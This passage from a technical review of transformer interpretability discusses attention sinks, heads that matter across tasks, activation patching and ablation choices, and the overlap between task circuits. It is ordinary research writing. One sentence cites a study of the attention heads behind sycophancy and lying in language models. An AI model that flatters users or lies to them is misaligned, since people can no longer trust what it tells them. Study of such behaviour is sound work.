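where $T$ is the number of tokens. A high score shows where the attention goes but not how much the head adds to the residual stream, because the contribution also depends on the vector that $W_{OV}$ produces. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and a name a weight of 0.1. If the vector for the first token has size 0.1 and the vector for the name has size 5, the first token contributes a vector of size 0.09 and the name one of size 0.5. The token with a ninth of the attention contributes more than five times as much.

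Sinks are common enough for this to matter. In a series of three papers from 2026, Xu classified the heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters at a time. One paper gives the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token as 43% to 78%, and attributes this range to another in the series, which reports 54% for Pythia 1B and 78% for OLMo 1B. The third, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), reports 57.8% for Pythia 1B, 75.8% for OLMoE and 80.9% for OLMo 1B. The papers don't explain the differences.

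A head counted as attending "mainly" to the first token may also give it only about 12% of its attention. Xu compared each head's attention to six kinds of target, including the first, previous and current tokens, and assigned the head to the kind that stood out most. The first token had to receive at least 30 times as much attention as it would if attention were uniform, which is about 12% in Xu's sequences of 256 tokens. These sequences consisted largely of random tokens, which may lack the patterns that many heads respond to. The share of heads assigned to the first token also varies between models, and was only 20% in a model of GPT-2 small's size trained on web text.

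During training, sinks appeared first in the middle layers. Layers 0 and 1 had none at any stage in the three models. Xu treats this absence as a property of the architecture, but that can't hold for all transformers, because L0H31, the universal head in Llama 3.1 8B that attends to the first token, is in layer 0.

Xu also followed heads that changed their behaviour. Three heads in Pythia 1B worked as induction heads early in training and later became sinks. Removing them early lowered accuracy on repeated patterns by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end made almost no difference (+0.3 points). In OLMoE, a former induction head that had become a duplicate-token head still mattered, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points out of a total of only about 5. So a head that turns into a sink may stop contributing to a task, even though it attends very strongly to the first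 token.

Some sink heads still matter for predictions. L4H10, the sink head that Li and Subramani found in all six of their task circuits, gave the first token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. A sink head may also affect a prediction through the little attention it gives to other tokens. On prompts that ask which city a named person lives in, Xu picked out five OLMo 1B heads that attended to the right city. All five were first-token heads by the 30-times rule. Removing three of them, one at a time, lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points.

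In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text can also act as a sink. In the plot of component importances, one group of 826 points lay apart from the others, and 823 of them were first full stops. At these tokens, heads and MLP blocks added almost nothing except in the first and last few layers. Until the last three layers, later tokens attended to this position much as they did to the first token of the text, and in one head they split their attention between the two. This also happened when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Ferrando and Voita say this could lead to errors in generated text, but they did not test it.

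### Heads that matter across many tasks

Another way to find generic heads is to score every head on many tasks and see whether the same ones consistently score highest. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* with OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They used 14 tasks, including science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, with zero, one or five solved examples before each question.

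Removing 4,608 heads one at a time for every task would have taken too long, so they estimated the importance of a head from gradients:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. The gradient $\partial L/\partial A_h$ gives the change in loss for a tiny change in the output, so the product roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the output were shrunk to zero. Unlike the measure for Llama 2 7B, this score reflects the head's effect on the correct answer, not just the size of its contribution.

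Bansal and colleagues then actually removed heads, in steps of 10%, beginning with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. They could remove only about 20% of the MLP blocks before accuracy fell, and fewer when the prompt contained solved examples.

The head rankings for different tasks were positively but not strongly correlated. With five solved examples, the rank correlation between two tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The lowest values involved ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task with long texts.

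The tasks had many of their most important heads in common, even when their full rankings differed. With no solved examples, the ranking for ReCoRD had a correlation of only 0.13 with the rankings for COPA and Winogrande, two tests of commonsense reasoning. But the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD overlapped by 71% with the top 30% for COPA and by 76% with the top 30% for Winogrande. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%.

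To test whether the shared heads help with other tasks, Bansal and colleagues pruned the model by the average ranking and measured its accuracy on two tasks not used to compute that ranking. On MathQA, a set of maths word problems, this worked almost as well as pruning by the task's own ranking. The MathQA result is weak support, because the model's accuracy was never much above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The average ranking did less well on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. LAMBADA is closer than MathQA to ordinary next-word prediction, so the heads that these 14 tasks share may not be the ones that matter for text in general.

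The important heads in OPT-66B were mostly in the middle layers, whereas the most active heads in Llama 2 7B were in the lower layers. The two results come from different models and different measures. A lower-layer head can add a large share of the vector at every token and still have little effect on the loss for a particular answer.

Induction heads seem to be part of the shared set. Bansal and colleagues scored each head on its ability to find an earlier occurrence of a token, using random sequences unrelated to the tasks. When they removed the 20% of heads that mattered least for the tasks, most of this ability remained, and it fell sharply only after they had removed 40%. They call this an overlap, not a causal link. A head could be good at induction and important for a task for separate reasons.

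Measurements on newer models also show a small number of important heads. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports that fewer than 7% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an importance above 0.001 for eight kinds of reasoning step. This figure depends on the cut-off, so it is hard to compare with the roughly 30% of heads that OPT-66B needed.

*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) compares general and specialised heads more directly. Its method adapts a model to a task by strengthening some heads and weakening others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary changes. Across four text-classification datasets, training changed some heads, such as L15H14, every time and others for only one dataset. Switching off two of the general heads lowered average accuracy modestly, from 70.68% to 66.81%, and doubling their output raised it to 71.67%. Because all four datasets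 involve classification, "general" here covers a fairly narrow range of tasks.

### A large contribution may not be a necessary one

Ferrando and Voita's importance scores describe what went into a vector, but they do not show whether the model's answer would change without a given head's contribution. A head may write a large vector that later components don't use, or one that another head would replace. Ferrando and Voita consider it an advantage that their method doesn't use interventions, since other heads can compensate for a removed head and make it look unimportant. That is a fair point if the aim is to describe what the model did on a prompt. But a generic component is defined as one that many predictions need, which depends on what happens when the component is removed.

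Disabling the heads that seem responsible for a prediction can have little effect on it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes tests on sequences in which a block of random tokens appears twice. Models predict the second copy much better than the first. Replacing the outputs of the five clearest induction heads, the obvious source of this gain, with their averages removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The two lowest figures were for GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%), both larger than GPT-2 small. In these two models, other heads evidently produced most of the gain once the five were disabled.

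A standard benchmark gives a broader test of the scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for finding circuits by building circuits of increasing size from each method's ranking. Everything outside the circuit received its values from a contrast prompt. They then measured faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves like the whole model has $f=1$. One of the benchmark's two scores averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over all circuit sizes, so a perfect score is 0. With the sizes Mueller and colleagues chose, a ranking that gave $f=0$ for every circuit smaller than the whole model would score about 0.75.

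Information flow routes did poorly at predicting which parts Llama 3.1 needs. They scored between 0.22 and 0.83, with an average of 0.59, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Mueller and colleagues got the best results from methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching and methods that learn which connections to keep.

However, the benchmark is somewhat unfair to methods that look for generic components. If a head's output is the same on the original and contrast prompts, swapping one output for the other has no effect, so including the head does not improve a circuit. A ranking that puts such heads near the top will score badly even if the model could not work without them.

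Removing the previous-token heads altogether is a better test of whether they are generic. Xu did this in the three models, taking out eight heads in Pythia 1B, nine in OLMo 1B and eight in OLMoE. On repeated patterns of random tokens, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in every model, although it had been only 1% to 5% to begin with. The results for more natural tasks were much less uniform. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

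| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Greater-than | 0 | −0.2 | −6 |
| Which city a person lives in | −5.8 | −32 | −37.6 |

Without its previous-token heads, Pythia 1B almost completely lost the ability to identify indirect objects, but it was as good as before at choosing a later year. OLMoE improved at identifying indirect objects. It had room to improve from its initial 58.6%, which was low mostly because it often ranked some other word above both names. Each of the three models needed its previous-token heads for at least one of these tasks, but no task needed them in all three.

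## What comparing two prompts removes from an explanation

Researchers usually find circuits by patching, not by removing heads. Patching a head has no effect if its output is the same on the original and contrast prompts, so a generic head can be missing from a circuit even if the model could not answer without it.

### Why an unchanged output scores zero

Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the contrast prompt and $a(x)$ a head's output on $x$. The score $m$ could be the logit difference. Patching replaces $a(x)$ with $a(x')$. If this is a small change, the score changes by approximately

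$$\Delta m \approx \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial m/\partial a$ is the rate at which the score changes with each entry of the head's output, including effects through later components. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

Nanda proposed this formula in *Attribution Patching* as a fast substitute for patching. Patching needs a separate run of the model for every head, whereas the formula needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. Nanda estimates that the formula is about 30,000 times faster for covering every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The approximation is decent for single heads but poor for the whole residual stream, where the change is larger.

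If the two outputs are identical, the first factor is zero, so the head scores zero however large the gradient is. Exact patching also gives zero, because replacing a vector with an identical one has no effect.

More often, the outputs are partly the same. Suppose the head adds $c + d$ on the original prompt and $c + d'$ on the contrast prompt, and let $g$ be the gradient of the score. Zeroing the head changes the score by about $-(c+d)\cdot g$, but patching changes it by about $(d'-d)\cdot g$, which doesn't include the shared part $c$. If $c$ contributes 3 to the logit difference, $d$ contributes 0.2 and $d'$ contributes nothing, zeroing the head lowers the score by 3.2 and patching lowers it by 0.2.

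Everything the model computes before the first changed token is the same on both prompts, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the greater-than task, the prompts with 1745 and 1701 share the opening "The war lasted from the year 17", so no head can show an effect at any of those seven tokens. Attention sinks also cancel easily. If both prompts begin with the same token, a head that attends mainly to that token reads the same vector from it on both.

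This partly explains why GPT-2 small's previous-token heads are not in the greater-than circuit. At "to", such a head writes information about "45", which differs between the prompts, so patching could detect it there. At the final "17", it writes information about "year", which is the same in both prompts. If the model uses that information to recognise that it should predict a year, this comparison cannot reveal it. The patching results cannot show how much was missed, but Xu's removal experiments suggest it was little, because removing the previous-token heads of three other models lowered greater-than accuracy by at most 6 points.

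A head can also score close to zero because its gradient is tiny, for instance when the model is already almost certain of the answer. Li and Subramani address this by averaging the gradient at five points on the path between the two prompts. This helps with small gradients but not with unchanged outputs, because the formula still multiplies the gradient by the difference in the head's output between the two prompts.

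### Three ways for a head to cancel

Patching can hide a head, and so can the logit difference, because it subtracts one answer's logit from another's. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. On the indirect-object task, it would raise "Mary" and "John" equally and leave the difference unchanged. They count this as an advantage, since the head helps the model predict a name but not choose the right one. Measuring the probability of "Mary" alone would detect the head if patching changed its output, but no score can detect a head whose output stays the same.

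The third comparison subtracts a head's importance on the contrast prompt from its importance on the original prompt. Ferrando and Voita's importance measures how much of a vector a head supplied, so the subtraction hides any head that supplied the same amount on both prompts, even if it supplied different information.

The invented numbers below show how these cancellations differ. Each pair gives what a head adds to the logits of "Mary" and "John", directly or through later heads, and the effects are additive. The contrast prompt uses three unrelated names.

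| Head | Adds to "Mary", "John" on the original | Adds to "Mary", "John" on the contrast | Fall in logit difference if zeroed | Fall in logit difference if patched | Importance on original minus contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always favours "Mary" | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 5% − 5% = 0 |
| B: raises both names if one repeats | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% − 1% = 4% |
| C: passes on whichever name it reads | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 5% − 5% = 0 |
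| D: active only if a name repeats | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 5% − 0% = 5% |

Head A contributes as much to the answer as C or D, but patching misses it because its output is the same on both prompts. Patching B would lower the logit of "Mary" by 3, but the logit difference doesn't show this effect. Subtracting importances removes C because C writes an equally large vector on the contrast prompt, even though that vector encodes a different name. Only D appears in all three right-hand columns.

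Head A is plausible. Nanda notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, regardless of the prompt. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped cancels this bias.

The logit difference can also make a head look helpful when it isn't. If the contrast prompt's right answer is "John", its logit difference is strongly negative. Any patch that damages the model enough to make all the logits similar will raise the difference towards zero, which looks like progress towards "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately.

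### Why previous-token heads are in one result and not the other

When Ferrando and Voita traced the indirect-object prompts, several heads outside the published circuit were active nearly every time. As one would expect of generic heads, they were also active on contrast prompts with three different names. They therefore disappeared when the researchers subtracted how often each head was active on the contrast prompts from how often it was active on the original prompts.

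The previous-token heads cancelled too, and Ferrando and Voita concluded that they are not specific to the task. Yet two of these heads, 2.2 and 4.11, are part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, also using three-name contrast prompts. If the heads are equally active on both kinds of prompt, it seems odd that patching detects them.

The difference comes from how the original contrast prompts were built. Wang and colleagues kept each sentence's template and replaced all the names with random single-token names, so that positions still matched. If "Mary", "John" and "John" become "Alice", "Tom" and "Paul", a previous-token head at "went" writes information about "John" on the original prompt and about "Tom" on the contrast prompt. Like head C in the table, it is equally active on both prompts but passes on a different name.

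The difference matters because the induction heads at the second "John" find "went" by using information about which token came before it. To find which earlier heads supply that information, Wang and colleagues patched each one's output only where it feeds into the induction heads' keys at "went". Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the largest effects. When their outputs are taken from the contrast prompt, "went" appears to follow "Tom", so the match fails and the logit difference falls.

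So the two findings are compatible. Subtracting one prompt's activity from the other's shows that the heads are equally active on both, and patching shows that the model uses the particular name they pass on. Neither finding shows that the heads are used only for this task.

Ferrando and Voita's subtraction is also coarse. A head that always exceeds the 3% threshold counts as 100% active, whether it supplies 4% of a vector or 20%. If its importance rose from 4% on the contrast prompts to 20% on the originals, the subtraction would still give zero. Subtracting the importances would detect this change, but it would still miss a head that passes on a different name in an equally large vector.

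The choice of contrast prompts also affects the standard check of the circuit. The 26 heads preserved 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each of the other 118 heads with its average on three-name prompts. They averaged separately for each template to preserve grammatical information, such as which word is a verb. The result shows that the model doesn't need the other heads to track these particular names, but not that the 26 heads could do the task without the others' usual output.

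### Different contrast prompts, different answers

The four S-inhibition heads show how much a result can depend on the contrast prompt. They tell later heads which name to avoid, using both the name itself and its position. Wang and colleagues patched all four together, with outputs from several kinds of prompt:

| Prompt that supplies the heads' output | What it changes | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
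| No patching | Nothing | 3.55 |
| Unrelated names in the same positions, still with a repeat | Name becomes uninformative | 2.45 |
| "When John and Mary went …, Mary gave" | Name reversed | 1.77 |
| "When John and Mary went …, John gave" | Position reversed | −0.99 |
| "When Mary and John went …, Mary gave" | Both reversed | −3.16 |

All of these prompts contain a repeated name, so the heads perform the same function on each. A researcher who used only unrelated names would conclude that the heads account for less than a third of the logit difference, while one who reversed both signals would find that the heads can completely reverse the answer. Both conclusions would be correct for the prompts compared, but the first would miss the stronger signal, which is position.

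Zhang and Nanda varied which words they changed in the prompts. They patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 as helpful. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they detected the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They also detected the two negative name movers with both replacements, but 9.9 was the only helpful head they detected with both.

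Neither version detected the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Only the second "John" differs between the two prompts, so everything the model computes before that word is the same, including what these heads write at "went". The experiment did detect induction head 5.5, which relies on that information.

In the second version, the previous-token heads' output does change, so there must be another reason. Zhang and Nanda patched in the opposite direction from Wang and colleagues, putting an output from the original prompt into a run on the contrast prompt. The contrast prompt replaces the first two names, so it doesn't contain "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Restoring the information that "went" follows "John" can't change that, whereas restoring a name mover's own output can help because that output already contains "Mary".

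Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up example to show that the direction of patching matters. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later MLP block responds to the two words together. Patching from random words into the original prompt finds both the head and the neuron, because the answer needs both. Patching from the original prompt into random words finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone supplies "Nobel" but not "Peace", while the neuron's restored output already reflects both words.

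The results for the two patching directions are reversed when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Patching one component's output from the contrast prompt into the original then has no effect, because the other component still produces the answer, while patching either component's original output into the contrast prompt restores the answer. A previous-token head provides an early intermediate result that is rarely enough by itself, so patching from the contrast prompt into the original is more likely to detect it.

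### Start years ending in 01 and 00

For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues used a contrast prompt with a start year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads active on ordinary prompts were almost equally active on the 01 prompts. This makes sense, because a model given 1701 still has to avoid predicting 1700. When Ferrando and Voita used a start year ending in 00, no two-digit ending was too small, and the greater-than heads became less important. They argue that this contradicts the original result and shows that patching is fragile.

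However, this comparison measured activity, not the effect of patching. A head that carries the start year should be active with both 45 and 01, but it carries a different year each time. As with the previous-token heads, patching can detect that difference even though subtracting activity can't. Zhang and Nanda confirmed this by patching with the 01 prompts. They detected heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, all of which Hanna and colleagues had also found.

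Subtracting activity on the 00 prompt therefore identifies heads that are less active when the model has nothing to rule out, while patching with 01 identifies heads that carry information about the year. A head might fit both descriptions, but the two tests need not agree. To show that patching itself is fragile here, Ferrando and Voita would have had to patch with each start year and compare the resulting circuits.

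### Noise instead of a second prompt

An experimenter can avoid writing a contrast prompt by adding random noise to the vector of an important token. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the token, using noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. On greater-than, they describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly different. These are the ones that the logit difference detected:

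| Method that detected the head | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.10, 9.1, 10.4 | None |
| Only replacement with 01 | 6.9, 8.11 | None |
| Only noise | 0.9, 8.10 | 6.1, 8.6, 9.5 |

On one task, the two methods agreed on three of the ten heads. On the indirect-object task, replacing the second "John" detected seven heads, and adding noise to it detected the same seven plus head 3.0, a duplicate-token head. So the large disagreement on the first task does not hold for patching in general.

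In tests on other models, the methods often identified the same layers but differed in how much those layers stood out. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made a group of MLP blocks look two to five times as important as replacement did. For addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, replacement made the layers stand out more, by a factor of up to four.

Noise probably causes trouble because it puts the model in a state that no real text produces. On normal indirect-object prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Replacing that "John" with "Mary" kept the normal pattern but swapped the names. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the information that the S-inhibition heads pass on, they recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only about half of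 it after noise.

Using noise instead of a matched prompt could also reveal more of the generic heads. A head that only detects whether a token is a number should give the same output for 45 and 01, so patching between matched prompts would miss it. A noisy vector may no longer resemble a number, and then the head's output changes and patching may detect it. But it would be hard to tell these heads apart from heads that the noise had disrupted.

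### What each kind of ablation leaves in place

Ablation makes a comparison too, even when there is no second prompt. If $r$ is the vector that replaces the head's output, the formula becomes

$$\Delta m \approx \big(r - a(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The choice of $r$ determines what the experiment removes:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The whole output | Nothing |
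| Average over the task's own prompts | Whatever varies between them | Whatever they all share, such as the fact that a name repeats |
| Average over contrast prompts | The same, plus features that only the task's prompts have | Grammar and wording common to both sets |
| Output on one other prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they happen to share |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resampled ablation let researchers study a precise task while ignoring general processing such as grammar. This also makes the two methods unsuitable for showing that a model can do without that processing. A head with a constant output scores zero under both, because both replace its output with an identical vector.

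*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) goes further and replaces the head's output with a constant chosen by optimisation. If the head's output is already constant, the chosen constant is at least as good, so removing the head should again not hurt performance. This is reasonable if the aim is to find heads that respond to the text, because even if the model depends on the constant vector, no head has to recompute it for each prompt.

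Zero ablation removes a head's constant output, so it may help identify generic heads, but it can also disrupt later components that rely on the head's average output as a constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to perform well when zeros, rather than averages, replaced the outputs of all other components. Some of the additional components may be generic heads that mean ablation had concealed, and others may only be compensating for the disruption.

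The choice of ablation method matters more in some cases than in others. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied circuits for editing strings of symbols. It reports closely similar results from zero and mean ablation for operations on two strings, but different results for operations on one string. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to languages with little training data, zero ablation gave more variable results. For several languages, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" preserved the most accuracy when zeros replaced all the other heads, although removing that set did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have removed some that were interfering with the answer.

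Averaging over a much wider range of text avoids some of these problems. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. To find a circuit, they replaced the activation of every part outside it with its average over the training data, rather than over the task's prompts. When information shared by all the task's prompts differs from that average, the circuit has to supply it.

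In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two signals from an early MLP block. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to predict the closing mark. If a researcher patched between a prompt with a double mark and one with a single mark, the second signal would change sign, but the first would be positive in both prompts and largely cancel. The resulting explanation would include the signal for the type of mark but not the signal the model uses to find the mark.

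Replacing a head's output with its average over wide-ranging text still preserves some generic output. If a head writes the same vector on all code, replacing that vector with the head's average changes nothing. Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which replaces parts with their values on randomly chosen training text. This preserves less, and they found the test much harder for their circuits to pass.

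### Is dependence on the contrast a flaw?

Nanda considers the cancellation the purpose of the method. To continue a sentence about Mary and John, a model has to recognise that a name should come next, that the next token starts with a space, and that the sentence calls for an indirect object. Comparing two such sentences reveals nothing about these steps, so a researcher can study how the model chooses between the names without first understanding everything else it does.

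Heimersheim and Nanda make the same case with "The Colosseum is in". If a researcher ablates part of the model and it no longer predicts "Rome", the missing part could have dealt with the landmark, the language or the kind of question. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version only the language. They also note that patching between sentences about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden will not find components that identify the answer as a country, because it is one in both.

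Ferrando and Voita criticize patching as subjective because the results depend on a contrast prompt that the researcher has to invent. They also point out that the need for matched prompts restricts patching to a few sentence templates, whereas their own measure works on any text.

They are right that the choice of prompts matters, and the S-inhibition results are better evidence for this than their own greater-than comparison. But "subjective" seems too strong, because anyone who patches with the same two prompts should get the same answer. The problem is calling the result "the circuit for indirect objects" without mentioning the contrast that produced it. Their own method also involves choices, such as the 3% threshold, and it doesn't test whether the model needs a particular head.

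Sometimes the choice of contrast has little effect on the explanation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, detects repeated segments. It compared four ways of altering the sequences, including masking, shuffling and substituting parts of them. The choice affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they revealed. This may be because all four alterations disrupt the repeat. The prompts used to study the S-inhibition heads differed in what they changed, and the results differed greatly.

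Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes between prompts for exploring what a component tracks and wide-ranging changes for confirming a whole circuit. Researchers often reuse existing prompts instead. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used the three-name contrast for all six of its versions of the indirect-object task. Reusing a contrast makes results easier to compare, but repeating a finding with the same contrast does not show whether that contrast hides something.

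A contrast prompt doesn't remove every generic component. Li and Subramani built all their circuits from differences between prompts and still found 17 components common to all six tasks. The MLP blocks among them transform every token, so their output changes whenever a token does. The attention sink L4H10 may have been included because the attention it gives to other tokens varies. Li and Subramani also measured the log-probability of the right answer. Unlike the logit difference, this metric doesn't cancel the effect of components that raise all the plausible answers together. Their overall conclusions held when they tested the circuits with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, so the overlap is not just a result of replacing outputs with zeros.

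## When circuits for different tasks share heads

A head that appears in the circuits for two tasks may be generic, or the tasks may have a step in common. Counting shared heads can't show which is true, because circuits can share heads by chance, use the same heads differently, or do the same thing with different heads.

### Choosing a name and choosing a colour

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a language model reuses its indirect-object circuit on a task that doesn't involve names. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, because GPT-2 small did poorly on the second task. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium is much the same as the one in GPT-2 small. One difference is that its negative mover head, 19.1, attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the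 model answer correctly. Head 19.1 has the largest direct effect of any head on the answer.

In the second task, Colored Objects, each prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour one of them is. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was correct only 49.6% of the time.

Both tasks require the model to select one item from several in the prompt and copy it. The two circuits follow similar steps:

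| Step | Indirect objects | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repeat | Duplicate-token and induction heads link the second "John" to the first | Duplicate-token and induction heads link the second "pencil" to the first |
| Guide the choice | Inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from "John" | Content gatherer heads steer the mover heads towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

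The circuits share 25 heads. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherer heads appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. To check the content gatherers' role, the experimenters stopped these heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

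### How many shared heads to expect by chance

The Jaccard index for the two circuits is 25/32, or 78%. The indirect-object circuit has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28. For two random sets of $k_A$ and $k_B$ heads from a model with $N$ heads, the expected number in common is

$$\frac{k_A k_B}{N} = \frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1$$

That would give a Jaccard index of about 4%, so the actual overlap is far above this chance level.

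However, circuits are not random sets, because heads that do a particular job tend to be in particular layers. GPT-2 Medium's mover heads are mostly in the last third of the model, so two circuits that both copy something will probably overlap more than random sets do. One can allow for this by drawing heads at random within each layer. If the circuits have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, and each layer has $n$ heads, the expected overlap becomes

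$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{n}$$

If two circuits each had four heads in each of the same seven layers, with 16 heads per layer, they would share one head per layer by chance, or seven in total. That is more than three times the simple estimate but far below 25. For two circuits of this size to share 25 heads by chance, both would have to fit into about two layers, but the Colored Objects circuit spans at least layers 6 to 19.

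*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses both kinds of chance level to compare the heads involved in sycophancy and lying. It selects the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads for each task, so the simple chance level is always about one head. Complete overlap would be about 20 times chance in a model with 384 heads and 32 times in a model with 1,024. Because this ratio grows with the number of heads, the paper also reports the fraction of heads shared.

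The result also depends on the cut-off for including a head in a circuit. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of patching, which they judged to be the smallest cut-off that included the relevant heads for both tasks. Shared heads can differ in importance between tasks. Head 15.14 is the most important mover for colours, while 18.5 matters much more for names. A stricter cut-off could put each in only one circuit.

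The choice of denominator matters too. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues also studied greater-than and a task that asks for a country's capital. They reported that the indirect-object circuit shared 17% of the greater-than circuit and 25% of the capitals circuit. But these percentages are shares of the smaller circuit and include its MLP blocks, whereas the 78% is a Jaccard index for heads alone. Counting only heads gives a more consistent comparison with the indirect-object circuit:

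| Other task | Shared heads | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Share of the smaller circuit's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | 25 | 2.1 | 78% | 89% |
| Capitals | 4 | 0.5 | 13% | 57% |
| Greater-than | 3 | 0.7 | 9% | 33% |

The capitals circuit has only seven heads, so it can share most of them and still have a low Jaccard index. The four heads it shares are movers, and the three that the greater-than circuit shares are induction heads. The functions of both kinds can be described without mentioning a task, so some overlap between these circuits is unsurprising.

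The overlap between the heads used for the names and colours tasks seems to disappear in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and none in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average in either model, so five is far more than expected by chance, while zero is the usual result for random sets.

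But the lack of overlap in GPT-2 XL doesn't show that the model solves the tasks differently. Of its top ten heads for names, four act as mover heads on both tasks and one acts as a negative mover on both, but all five fall outside the top ten for colours. A list of ten also covers a smaller share of the heads in a larger model, where more heads may be able to do the same job.

### Testing whether shared heads do the same job

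Merullo and colleagues used the inhibition heads to test the connections between heads. On Colored Objects, these heads attend to the colours but don't favour the wrong ones. Patching in other outputs for them even improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The researchers therefore forced each of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to put half its attention on each wrong colour. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

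The higher accuracy is weaker evidence than the change in the mover heads. The experimenters had to know the right answer to choose the wrong colours, and directing the negative mover to those colours should lower their logits regardless of how the rest of the model works. After the intervention, the mover heads gave 8.7 percentage points less attention to wrong colours and 2.7 points more to the right one, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled. Inhibition heads have the same effect on mover heads in the indirect-object task, so the connection between them works for colours as well as names, even though the model doesn't normally use it effectively for colours.

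Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared tasks that are more obviously alike. GPT-2 small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months, as in "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March", followed by two more people. The contrast prompts put the members out of order, for example by replacing "1 2 3" with "8 1 4". The circuits for all three tasks included four heads whose removal lowered the logit difference by more than 20% every time:

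| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
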